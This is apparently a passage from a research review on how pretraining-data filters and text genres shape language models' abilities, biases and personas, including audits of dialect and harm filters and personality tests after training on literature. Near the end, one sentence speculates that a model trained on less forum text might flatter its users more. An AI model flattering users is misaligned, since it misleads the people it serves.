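In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a wider range of text than school newspapers. They found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with an "about" page and extracted from it the site owner's interests, location and, for individuals, social roles such as "designer" or "mother". They then took another page at random from each site and ran it through ten filters, six for quality and four that check whether a page is in English.

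One of the quality filters was a replica of GPT-3's. Keeping only the 10% of pages it scored highest would retain 38% of the pages from correspondents' sites, 37% from game developers' sites, and 34% from essayists' and historians' sites. Removing only the lowest-scoring 10% would discard a third of the pages from home inspectors' sites and about a quarter from estate agents' sites.

Which roles scored well depended on the trusted text. With Wikipedia alone, pages by laureates, sopranos, conductors and composers scored highest. Pages by wedding planners and by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama" scored badly. If the developer removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, the "momma" and "mama" group would lose about a fifth of theirs.

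Topic again explains much of this. It affected the quality scores more than the author's region or whether the site belonged to a person or an organisation. Filters for educational value also favour certain subjects. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz scored 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas with FineWeb-Edu's filter and found that the pages passing its usual cutoffs clearly over-represent some areas. Science was among the highest-scoring subjects.

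Some results in *AboutMe* are evidence against the idea that quality filters simply favour privileged writers. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations did score lower, but the relationship was small, and a country's wealth was not significantly related to its scores. Individuals' pages generally scored higher than organisations' pages, partly because many organisations' pages are short and repetitive. The researchers had expected the opposite, since organisations can pay for editing. The language filters had the clearest regional effect. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Some of the Eastern Asian pages it removed mix English with another language, and others are in English but contain so many names that they are misclassified as another language.

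#### Authors of stylish pages

*QuRating* provides the only direct evidence here on selection for beautiful prose. It applied its own ratings to the same websites and sampled 10% of the pages at the mild setting of τ = 2, so a role unaffected by style selection would keep 10% of its pages.

| Selecting for | Roles that gained most | Roles that lost most |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Art therapist (17%), celebrant, laureate, travel writer and wedding planner (16%) | "MVP" (7%), hacker, YouTuber and breeder (8%) |
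| Required expertise | Postdoctoral fellow (22%), research associate (21%) | "Mommy", crafter and quilter (6%) |

Wedding planners gained from selection for style, although they were among the biggest losers under the Wikipedia filter, so the filters don't all favour the same privileged group. Selection for style also slightly favoured Europe. Sites linked to Southern and Western Europe kept 12% of their pages, while those linked to Eastern and Southern Asia kept 8%.

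When the researchers selected mildly for style, even the most favoured author role gained by a factor of only 1.7, and an art therapist's page was about twice as likely to be kept as a YouTuber's. The differences were far larger when they kept only the top-rated pages. They did not train models on these samples, and they wrote that the effect of such imbalances on models was "not well documented yet".

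### African American Language

Occupation is only loosely tied to how a person writes. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) directly examines a variety of English, African American Language (AAL), which many Black Americans use. AAL is rule-governed and has features such as the habitual "be", as in "he be driving", which describes something a person does regularly.

The researchers used a classifier to find documents in African American Language (AAL) in 12 open training corpora. It labelled 0.18% of documents as AAL in RedPajama-v2, the least filtered corpus, and 0.007% in an earlier RedPajama corpus. The share was about 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb selected for educational value. That selection seems to have cut the share by a factor of about thirty.

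They then tested 16 filters on equal numbers of web pages that the classifier had labelled as AAL and as White Mainstream English, the variety usually found in news and on Wikipedia. Thirteen filters gave the AAL pages lower scores on average. These were 11 of the 14 quality filters, the one language filter and the one toxicity filter. The study reports differences in standardised scores rather than removal rates, so it is better evidence of the direction of the bias than of how much text the filters would remove.

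Two of the three exceptions were filters that used Wikipedia as their trusted text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found that the text a filter selects can drift away from the text it is meant to imitate. That finding fits these exceptions better than the idea that a filter simply prefers whatever resembles its trusted text.

The filter test may overstate the bias against AAL for two reasons. First, the AAL pages were about a third shorter than the others on average, and many quality filters score long documents higher. Second, the classifier was unreliable. When three AAL speakers read a sample of texts from C4, a corpus that Google made from Common Crawl, they found features of AAL in fewer than a third of the texts that the classifier had been most confident about. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The filter test used pages that the classifier had labelled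 with the same high confidence, so some of the bias it found may come from filters reasonably rejecting lists.

Among AAL texts, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than tweets or hip hop lyrics. Such transcripts are rare on the web, so filters that favour them have few to select.

#### How authentic the surviving text is

The three readers also judged 51% of the C4 texts that did contain features of AAL unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to have been written by a human. The others included forum posts that exaggerated the dialect and posts from company accounts that used it for marketing, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the documents that the classifier had labelled as AAL shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics.

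Such judgments can be wrong. In an earlier study, readers thought 21% of AAL texts by real people were unnatural or probably not human, though 51% is much higher. The three readers also judged about a quarter of the texts to reinforce stereotypes, but their agreement on this was no better than chance.

The authenticity of text in African American Language (AAL) may matter more for a model's personas than the number of documents. If the persona selection account is right, a model learns what AAL speakers are like from the AAL text it is trained on. A model that learned mainly from lyrics, adverts and imitations could end up with a caricature, and more text from the same sources would only reinforce it. Deas and colleagues did not test whether this happens in any model.

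### Filters for harm

Critics often discuss quality filters together with harm filters, but harm filters look for hateful, sexual or dangerous content, so a well-written page can fail one. C4's developers removed every page that contained a word from a block list of mostly sexual terms. According to the counts in *Data Caricatures*, this step removed 8% of all documents, reducing the corpus from 395 million to 365 million, but 37% of the documents that the classifier had labelled as AAL.

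Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the harm filters that developers use. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

A later audit looked at individual sentences. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs while people are using it. Four of the seven systems flagged sentences that mention transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences that mention cisgender people:

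| System | What it is | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | Block list used for C4 | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama-Guard | Guardrail | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Only the first of these systems selects training text. Another pretraining filter, a list of slurs, showed the opposite pattern, flagging 5.7% of cisgender mentions and 3.5% of transgender ones. The Shutterstock list also flagged 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men.

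The rates are high because the researchers calculated them on sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. In ordinary web text the rates would be lower, and the ratios could be different. A higher rate for one group could also reflect the kind of page that mentions the group. For instance, if many of the sentences about transgender people came from pornographic sites, a list of sexual words would flag those sentences more often because of their sexual content rather than because they mention transgender people.

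Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which to remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails had flagged. For example, they would have kept a flagged sentence from a review that described a drag queen in a film as a stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera. These figures are not error rates for the filters, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students agreed with each other 85% of the time, but their agreement after correcting for chance was a moderate 0.46. Still, the audit gives good reason to think that a list of words is a crude way to find harmful text.

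None of this bears directly on selecting polished text. A developer could use a harm filter without a quality filter, or the reverse, and a model's attitudes towards transgender people might depend mostly on the harm filter.

### Does a skewed corpus change a model's views?

A defender of filtering can accept that filters favour some writers but deny that this affects a model's values. Even a heavily filtered corpus contains millions of writers, and their opinions may be much the same as those of the writers left out.

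Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, provide the best evidence for this reply. They used language models to classify samples from four pretraining and midtraining corpora and two post-training datasets. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in the first four. For eight policy issues, such as migration and the environment, they then computed each corpus's stance:

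(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting + opposing documents)

The stances of the four pretraining and midtraining corpora correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, although their developers had filtered them differently. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation largely preserves a corpus's political direction.

They also asked the models trained on these datasets to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides, collecting 2,160 answers to each statement. Across the eight issues, a model's stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in its training data. Together, the two results suggest that models pick up the politics of their data and that filtering hardly changes them.

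The first result is weaker than it looks because correlation doesn't measure how strong opinions are. For example, a corpus with stances of 0.8 on environmental protection, 0.4 on welfare and −0.4 on restricting migration correlates perfectly with one whose stances are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.2, although the second is only half as one-sided. Among the corpora studied, the two least curated, The Pile and RefinedWeb, differed significantly from the other two in the strength of their leanings on both foreign and economic policy.

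The study also compared four corpora with each other, rather than one corpus before and after filtering. All of them had already been through some selection. If every developer's filters removed the same opinions, the corpora would still resemble each other, and the comparison would not detect the effect.

The correlation between models and data has a different problem. Since the corpora are so similar, a model that matches its own training data will also match data it never saw. If a model's stances have a correlation of a with its own corpus, and that corpus has a correlation of b with another one, the model's correlation with the other corpus must be at least

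ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.88 and b = 0.96, this comes to 0.71. The model and both corpora could also resemble each other because they all reflect opinions that are common online. Each correlation uses only eight issues, so the uncertainty is wide. The plausible range for Falcon was 0.46 to 0.98, and the correlation for Pythia was not statistically significant.

Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations do not show what would happen if a developer changed the data. To find out, someone would have to train the same model on filtered and unfiltered versions of one corpus and compare the two models' stances.

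#### From a biased sample to a biased character

A filter that strongly disfavours a group may hardly change how common a trait is in the text. Suppose rural writers produce 20% of a corpus and urban writers produce the rest, and that 30% of the rural text is blunt, compared with 25% of the urban text. A filter that is half as likely to keep rural text as urban text reduces the rural share to 11%, but the share of blunt text falls only from 26% to 25.6%. Removing all the rural text would reduce it only to 25%. A filter substantially changes how common a trait is only if the trait differs a lot between the text it keeps and the text it drops.

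A model also learns how people write in particular contexts, rather than averaging over them. A model trained on less text from rural writers will probably be worse at continuing a rural writer's post, but the Assistant won't necessarily become more urban. Post-training also changes the Assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, it lowered every model's scores for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, whatever the pretraining data.

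The more likely harm from a skewed sample is that the model misunderstands some users and serves them less well, even if its character is even-handed. Ziems and colleagues note that performance falls on many tasks when users write in non-standard varieties of English, and they trace such gaps partly to how developers select data.

A filter most plausibly affects a model's character when it acts on how writers relate to their readers. The replica of GPT-3's filter gave lower scores to opinion pieces that used "I" or "you", and to exam questions that invited personal stories. Another kind of filter scores pages by how well a language model trained on Wikipedia predicts them. Ziems and colleagues expect it to keep mainly third-person prose in a neutral, semi-formal style. A corpus filtered this way would contain less writing in which people confide in a reader or give advice from their own experience,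 which could make a base model more detached.

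## What fiction and register do to a model's abilities

A filter that removes opinion, fiction or personal advice from a corpus could change a model's abilities as well as its character. Researchers have studied the effect on abilities far more. They train models on text of different genres or registers, then compare scores on tests of knowledge, grammar or reading comprehension. These data ablations examine one step in how filtering shapes a model, from the text that remains to what the model learns from it.

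Ability tests are still relevant to a model's character. If register had no effect on a model's abilities, we would have less reason to expect it to affect the model's persona. Developers also use the scores to choose training text, so the tests help determine which writers a model learns from.

### Early experiments with filters and books

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two open corpora, C4 and The Pile. Their quality filter was the classifier Google used for its earlier models PaLM and GLaM. It favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites.

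The filter treated books as a model of good writing. Removing the 9% of C4 that it scored lowest improved question answering by 2.5% on average. Academic and biomedical questions gained about 6%, although the filter gives academic and biomedical writing low scores. Performance on questions about books fell by 2.2%, and by 6.7% when the strictest filtering left only 46% of the text.

The researchers also removed one source at a time from The Pile. Books made up 7% of the text, and removing them lowered average question-answering performance by 2.7% and performance on common-sense questions by 6.5%. Removing an equally large open copy of WebText lowered the average by 1.4%. The researchers trained only one model on each version, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

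They measured one kind of behaviour, how often a model continued a prompt with insulting, obscene or hateful text. Quality filtering increased this. Removing books reduced it by 6.2%, more than removing any other source, probably because the books contained unusually large amounts of profanity and sex. However, most of that reduction comes from one of three tests, on which the score fell from 4.6 to 4.0. That drop is smaller than the 0.7 margin of error on the 4.6.

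Toxic output is better evidence of a persona than an exam score is, but it is still weak evidence. A base model trained on many thrillers may continue a hostile scene with an insult because such scenes in thrillers often contain insults. Longpre and colleagues did not test how an assistant built on these models would treat its users.

### Training on one register at a time

Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, sorted English web pages by register instead of by quality. An automatic classifier gave each page one or more labels from a scheme of nine main registers and 25 narrower ones. The researchers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each of twelve selections, using up to 100 billion tokens, and tested the models on nine multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, common sense, and physical and social situations.

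| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Lyrical (song lyrics and poems) | 35.8 |
| Persuasive (adverts and commercial sites) | 39.3 |
| News | 41.8 |
| Discussion forums | 43.1 |
| Narrative (news and blogs) | 44.1 |
| How-to instructions | 44.7 |
| Opinion (reviews, opinion blogs, sermons) | 44.7 |
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2 |
| Unselected mixture of all registers | 45.7 |
| Instructions and descriptions | 46.6 |
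| Instructions, descriptions and opinion | 47.5 |
| Instructions, descriptions, opinion and narrative | 47.2 |

Random guessing would score about 31 on average, so the lyrical model learned little that these tests could detect. Lyrics and poems were scarce, so the model trained on them about five times. The researchers doubt that repetition was the problem, because the model was already the weakest after its first 2 billion tokens. They point out that none of the benchmarks measures poetic ability.

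Adding opinion text unexpectedly raised the average score by almost a point, mostly through gains on general knowledge and common sense. All the mixtures had the same total length, so the score rose even though the model saw less of the other text. People explaining their views on a product or policy mention many everyday facts that an encyclopedia leaves out, which could explain the gain, though Myntti and colleagues did not test this. A filter that marks down opinion pieces for using "I" and "you", as the replica of GPT-3's filter did, may therefore remove useful text.

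The model trained on narrative text did well on questions about social situations and on working out whom a pronoun refers to, but it was barely better than chance on the harder science questions. This is only weak evidence about storytelling because much of the narrative text was news. However, the model beat one trained on news alone, so the blogs and other narratives probably helped.

None of the twelve selections was fiction, and the researchers did not separate good writing from bad within a register. They measured only the share of correct answers. If the model trained on sermons and reviews had been more judgmental than the one trained on recipes, these tests would not have detected it.

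### Norwegian novels and newspapers

The most direct test of fiction's effect comes from Norway. Authors and publishers had asked for compensation if developers trained models on their work, and the government wanted to know how much that work contributed to a model's performance. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) could use nearly every book ever published in Norwegian, because the National Library has digitised them.

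Researchers pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model without publishers' copyrighted books and newspapers. They then continued pretraining copies of it on nine selections of that material, with the same number of training steps for each. The fiction selection contained 117,000 books and 5.3 billion words. They tested each model on 28 tasks, grouped into nine skills, and added up the nine scores.

| Skill | Before | Fiction | Nonfiction | Newspapers |
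|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 69.5 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.3 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 41.6 |
| Common sense | 39.9 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 37.8 |
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 41.2 | 52.5 | 58.2 |
| Summarisation | 32.5 | 28.4 | 29.5 | 29.3 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 37.3 | 38.9 | 52.9 |
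| Variety and readability | 59.7 | 64.3 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| **Total** | **414.0** | **408.2** | **427.4** | **440.4** |

The total score across the nine skills fell by 1.4% with fiction and rose by 6.4% with newspapers, so de la Rosa and colleagues concluded that fiction seemed to be harmful. However, fiction improved four of the skills and produced the most varied prose of any selection. Reading comprehension and summarisation fell with all nine selections, so those losses probably come from the extra training and not from novels in particular. On the other seven skills combined, the fiction model gained 2.6 points.

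It still did much worse than the newspaper model, which gained 32 points on the same seven skills. Nearly all of that came from translation and Norwegian language, which the researchers tested with comma placement, error correction and idioms. Professionally edited news is good training in comma rules, which novelists often break on purpose.

The comparison may also be unfair to fiction because there was less of it. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the fiction model repeated its books more than twice as often as the nonfiction model. The detailed scores show that translated books also lowered the total, to 409.5, although the researchers report that only fiction did. The translated books were the smallest selection, at 4.7 billion words, so repetition may explain part of both results.

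The score for variety and readability could have detected a benefit of fiction, since it measures how much a model repeats itself and how long its words and sentences are. But no task tested inventing a plot, understanding a character's motives or writing a convincing scene, and the researchers call for new benchmarks of creative writing, plot understanding and descriptive language. Fairness and truthfulness is the skill closest to values. Fiction lowered it by 5.5 points, but so did newspapers, so the fall is not evidence that made-up stories make a model less truthful.

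Post-training also reduced the differences. A model pretrained from the start on a corpus that included all the copyrighted material scored 28 points higher than the model pretrained without it. After both had trained on about 5,000 example instructions, the gap was 13 points.

Meta found the opposite for fiction in English. Court documents from a copyright case describe the experiments. The company replaced some of its training data with books from the pirate library LibGen, according to dev.ua. A Business Insider article reposted by the blog newscontroller (2025) reports that adding only fiction improved the score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, by 6%, compared with 4.5% for a mixture of science, technology and fiction books. These are second-hand reports of a few figures, with no details of the models, but they suggest that the Norwegian result depends on the tasks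 or on what the model was already trained on.

### What novels add to an encyclopedia

Average scores can also hide a change in how a model represents people. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained two copies of BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts a hidden word from the words on either side. One copy trained on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels from Smashwords, a site for self-published books. Many of the novels were romances, thrillers and fantasies, so the experiment tests the effect of fiction, not literary quality.

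The Wikipedia model correctly predicted 65% of the hidden words in Wikipedia articles that neither model was trained on, and the mixed model predicted 63%. The Wikipedia model's average loss was 1.72 (a perplexity of 5.6), and the mixed model's was 1.88 (a perplexity of 6.6). The mixed model's worse results are unsurprising, since it was trained on a quarter less Wikipedia text.

Even so, the mixed model was reliably better at about two dozen words in those same articles. They included "you", "your", "she", "him" and "them", words for possibilities such as "could" and "would", and "know", "want", "say" and "asks". A few, such as "scorer" and the euro sign, don't fit the pattern. The mixed model did worse on personal names, and "michelle" and "ronnie" were among the five words on which it fell furthest behind.

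In an encyclopedia, a name usually belongs to a real person, whom a model can learn about from other articles. A pronoun instead refers to someone the passage has already mentioned, so to choose between "she" and "him", the model has to track who is present and what each of them is doing. "You" requires a speaker and a listener, which encyclopedia prose rarely has outside quotations.

The difference was much larger on unseen novels, where the Wikipedia model predicted 54% of hidden words correctly and the mixed model predicted 66%. Roland and So looked at the passages where training on fiction had helped most, one from each of fifty authors. Every passage had several characters talking, thinking about each other or touching. In one, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and understands that he wants to argue, just before he gives in.

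These skills matter for an assistant, which also has to address a "you" and work out what that person wants. Novels may therefore help a model learn to represent personas in general. But the experiment measured word prediction, not which persona a model would adopt. It doesn't show that the text has to be fiction either, because the comparison model was trained only on an encyclopedia. A model might have learned the same things from forum threads or interviews.

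Roland and So also had each model generate fifty sentences without a prompt. The Wikipedia model wrote about elections, birds' nests and chart positions. About half of the mixed model's sentences contained dialogue and another quarter described characters' thoughts or actions, although novels supplied only a quarter of its training words. If this held for larger models, a modest amount of fiction could affect a model's default voice more than its share of the data suggests. Fifty sentences is a small sample, though, and the generation method tends to favour common words, which may have increased the share of novel-like sentences.

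Newer models also seem to process stories partly through distinct mechanisms. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) identified internal features of Gemma and Llama models that are associated with narrative. Switching these off harmed story completion more than switching off the same number of random features, in all four tested languages for Gemma but only in English for Llama. The experiment altered trained models, not their training data, so it cannot show that training on fiction created the features.

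### Formal and informal Québec French

*Register Always Matters* trained models from scratch. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Khan, Khoury and Kosseim, 2026) tested whether register still matters for models already pretrained on a great deal of text. It continued pretraining nine existing models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 30 million tokens of Québec French each. The formal text was literature, Wikipedia articles and news. The informal text was mostly forum posts, with some social media, comments and transcribed speech.

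In the main test, models chose the meaning of each of 4,633 regional expressions from ten definitions. Training on formal text raised scores by 1.2 points on average, while training on informal text, such as people's everyday posts, lowered them by 4.0 points on average and made eight of the nine models worse. On a comparable test of standard French expressions, informal text raised the scores of all nine models, by 5.0 points on average. Grammar scores hardly changed.

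The researchers then varied the mixture in smaller steps for CroissantLLM, a small French-English model that had gained the most from formal text. It scored 27.5% before the extra training and 35.7% after training on formal text alone. The score fell steadily as informal text replaced formal text, to 33.7% for an even mixture and 28.2% for informal text alone. Doubling the amount of text in the even mixture added only 0.1 points.

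"Formal" covers three different genres here, so the researchers also removed one genre at a time while keeping the total constant. Removing the literature lowered CroissantLLM's score from 33.7% to 28.3%, while removing the Wikipedia articles, which made up twice as much of the corpus as the literature, left it at 33.8%. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from the literature. Khan and colleagues suggest that these older, public-domain works contain traditional expressions that modern writing seldom uses. If so, the advantage comes from the books' age and vocabulary and may have nothing to do with their polish.

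Removing the literature also gave the lowest perplexity on Québec French, 10.5 instead of 15.9, but the worst understanding of its expressions. The researchers explain that prediction became easier without dense literary prose. A developer who judged the training text by perplexity alone would have discarded the literature, which was the most useful part.

The averages do not show every loss. CroissantLLM's score on a French version of BoolQ fell from 56.2% to 37.7% after training on formal text, while its Québec French scores improved. Training on the full mixture gave a BoolQ score of 40.5%, which fell to 35.2% when the literature was removed. This agrees with Meta's finding that fiction helps on this kind of test, but the French version has only 178 questions.

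Stronger models had less to gain. Formal text slightly lowered the scores of the 14-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model, and informal text lowered the largest model's score by 7.8 points. The training method made only small changes to each model, so longer training might have different effects. Khan and colleagues tested only understanding, not whether the models wrote differently or treated users differently afterwards.

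### How test scores decide what to keep

Developers use experiments like these to decide what goes into the training data. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) describe better task performance as the typical goal of data curation. To pursue that goal, they sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. They then trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for each of two benchmarks.

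The best text mixtures for the two benchmarks were very different. For MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, the best mixture had much more science, history and health, and more academic writing. For HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short description, the best mixture had more text about hobbies and fashion, and many more tutorials. A mixture designed for both raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average on nine tasks from 51.6 to 54.6.

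The same study helps to explain why filters for educational value work. FineWeb-Edu's filter selects roughly the same topics and formats as the mixture designed for MMLU. Copying the filter's proportions of topics and formats, without scoring individual pages, kept up to 84% of the improvement. Much of the filter's benefit therefore comes from changing the mix of topics and formats in the training data. Selecting for beautiful prose had hardly any such benefit in QuRating's experiments.

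Developers also choose benchmarks for convenience. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares filters by pretraining models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and keeps only benchmarks on which early test models score better than chance, improve steadily during training and rank in a consistent order. These requirements are sensible for a test of ability, but a measure of warmth, bluntness or moral outlook would often fail them, because there is no reason to expect a model to become steadily warmer as it trains on more text.

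A developer can therefore change a model's character without noticing. In Myntti and colleagues' experiments, adding discussion forums to the mixture of instructions, descriptions, opinion and narrative lowered the average score from 47.2 to 46.4, so a developer guided by the scores would leave the forums out. Forums are also where strangers ask for advice, disagree and tell each other they are in the wrong. A model trained on less of this might flatter its users more, or it might be more polite and no less honest. Some researchers have given personality tests to models trained on Project Gutenberg books, but none of the ablations described here included a personality test or a measure of sycophancy.

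## Personality and moral outlook after training on literary or period text

Wang and colleagues come closest to testing whether literature changes a model's personality. They continued pretraining eleven copies of Llama-3-8B, each on a different selection of about 69 million tokens of text. They then gave the original model and the eleven copies the same Big Five questionnaire of about a thousand items. One selection came only from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of classic books whose copyright has expired. Most of the others combined two or three sources to suit an imagined character, such as research abstracts and medical papers for a biomedical expert. One combined Gutenberg with Wikipedia.

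| Trait (scored 1 to 5) | Original model | After Gutenberg | After Gutenberg and Wikipedia | Average of the ten selections other than Gutenberg alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.13 | 3.12 | 2.88 | 3.00 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 3.19 | 2.93 | 3.13 |
| Extraversion | 3.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 3.02 |
| Agreeableness | 3.07 | 3.03 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| Neuroticism | 3.14 | 2.75 | 3.06 | 2.94 |

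Gutenberg changed the first four traits less than the average selection did. Openness hardly changed, although the researchers had expected the rich vocabulary of literature to raise it. Only neuroticism changed much, falling by 0.39 to the lowest score of any model in the study.

### How much of the change could be chance

The paper doesn't report how many items measure each trait. If the thousand items split evenly, each average rests on 200 answers, and its standard error is the standard deviation divided by √200. For neuroticism, the standard deviation was 1.41 before the extra training and 1.15 after it, which gives standard errors of 0.100 and 0.081. The standard error of the difference is then

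√(0.100² + 0.081²) ≈ 0.13

Neuroticism therefore fell by about three standard errors. The other four changes are each at most 1.4 standard errors, so they could easily be noise.

A difference of three standard errors would arise by chance about once in 400 comparisons. But with eleven models and five traits, there are 55 comparisons here. If they are independent, the probability of at least one difference this large arising by chance is about one in eight. Because all the models answered the same items, comparing their answers item by item would be a more sensitive test, but the paper reports only averages.

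Some of the fall in neuroticism is also unrelated to literature. Ten of the eleven models scored lower than the original, including those trained on patent-style legal and philosophical text and on programming forums. Either continued pretraining on any text tends to lower the score, or the original model's score happened to be high. The Gutenberg model scored lowest, but only 0.19 below the average of the other ten, or about two standard errors, and the lowest of eleven scores would be somewhat below that average by chance alone.

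The model trained on a mixture of Gutenberg and Wikipedia scored 3.06, close to the original. If old books made a model calmer, half as much Gutenberg text should have produced part of the effect. The only other selection that included Wikipedia scored 3.15, the highest of all. Wikipedia may cancel Gutenberg's effect, or Gutenberg may have little effect.

The questionnaire scores could also reflect the model's answering habits. The original model scored above the midpoint on all five traits, including neuroticism, which might happen if it tended slightly to agree with any statement. After training on Gutenberg, its answers clustered nearer the middle of the scale, with the standard deviation for openness falling from 1.44 to 1.14. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, also fell in all seven subject groups, for example from 53.0% to 48.4% in science and mathematics. A model that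 understands questions less well may answer a questionnaire differently even if its temperament hasn't changed.

### Whether features of the prose explain the scores

Wang and colleagues describe a "causal link" between the language of a corpus and the personality of the model. They measured five features in 200,000-token samples from each selection and predicted which trait each feature would affect. For instance, they predicted that commands would make a model more extraverted and that sentences that swing between positive and negative feeling would make it more neurotic.

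The published scores allow a simple test, which is to correlate each feature with its predicted trait across the eleven models:

| Feature of the text | Predicted effect | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences that are commands | More extraversion | −0.32 |
| Variety of vocabulary | More openness | −0.13 |
| Average sentence length | More conscientiousness | 0.34 |
| Variation in positive and negative feeling | More neuroticism | −0.32 |
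| Impersonal rather than personal pronouns | Less agreeableness | −0.09 |

With eleven models, a correlation must be above about 0.60 or below about -0.60 to be statistically significant. None of these comes close, and three have the opposite sign to the one predicted. The Gutenberg result contradicts the prediction about feeling, because Gutenberg's sentences varied most in emotional tone but the model trained on them scored lowest on neuroticism.

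Wang and colleagues explain such mismatches by combining features. Mathematical writing and technical forums both use "I", "we" and "you" often, but only the model trained on mathematical writing came out agreeable (3.14, against 2.88 for the forum model). They attribute the difference to the forums' emotional variation, which they link to frustrated, corrective exchanges. However, the business selection had almost the same pronoun use as the technical one and nearly as much emotional variation, and its model scored 3.08. With five features, five traits and only eleven models, it is easy to find a combination of features that fits any one result.

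To establish a cause, the researchers would have to change one feature and keep the rest the same, for example by rewriting the same texts with more commands. But their selections differ in subject, genre, age and style at once. Project Gutenberg's books are both literary and old, so either property could explain a change after training on them.

### Bestselling novels, decade by decade

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, varied the age of the books and kept the genre the same. They divided 593 bestselling novels published between 1950 and 2019 by decade, then trained separate copies of Llama 3 70B, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B on each decade's novels. All three models had already been post-trained as assistants, so this was fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

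The researchers cut the novels into passages and trained the models to complete them. They then tested the models with unfinished sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is...". Each model completed each sentence 50 times, and GPT-4 sorted the completions by the gender, race, religion or sexual orientation of the person described. The training clearly had some effect. Before this training, less than 1% of the people, places and organisations named in Llama's answers to a set of test prompts also appeared in the 1950s novels, and afterwards 23% did.

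The table below compares the models trained on 1950s novels with those trained on 2010s novels. Each figure is a percentage of 50 completions.

| Completion | Llama 3 70B | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive is a woman | 8 → 22 | 20 → 22 | 14 → 30 |
| A woman keeps the house clean | 50 → 18 | 34 → 16 | 32 → 28 |
| A man is engaged to a man | 2 → 22 | 6 → 10 | 2 → 34 |
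| A woman is engaged to a woman | 2 → 12 | 2 → 10 | 16 → 22 |
| A Muslim defaced the monument | 22 → 48 | 22 → 32 | 38 → 42 |
| The brilliant mathematician is Black | 28 → 6 | 20 → 34 | 14 → 10 |

Madhusudan and colleagues emphasise Llama's results and state that the trends hold for all the models. The evidence is best for the increase in same-sex engagements and the decrease in women keeping house, which both appeared in all three models. The trend for mathematicians reversed in Gemini. Even in Llama, it did not extend to surgeons, 24% of whom were Black in the 1950s model's completions and 26% in the 2010s model's.

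The smaller changes between decades can't support much interpretation. In Llama's completions, the share of women among chief executives rose from 4% in the 1980s model to 12% in the 1990s model, or from two completions to six, which the researchers connect with third-wave feminism. They also link the attacks of September 11, 2001 to a rise in the association between Islam and vandalism, from 26% in the 1990s model to 38% in the 2000s model. But the figure was already 34% for the 1960s and 36% for the 1980s, and with 50 completions each, a gap of 12 points is only 1.3 standard errors.

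Even so, the study is better evidence on outlook than the Gutenberg experiment. All the books were professionally edited popular fiction, so differences between decades probably come more from what the novels depict than from how well they are written. A style filter would be unlikely to favor one decade over another, although the choice of decade would affect how a model portrays women and gay people.

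However, the test measures what a model portrays, not what it would recommend. The test sentences begin with the same instruction as the training examples, so a model may simply continue in the style of a 1950s novel. A novelist can write a scene in which every executive is a man without approving of it. Nobody asked these models whether women should run companies or checked whether they gave women different career advice.

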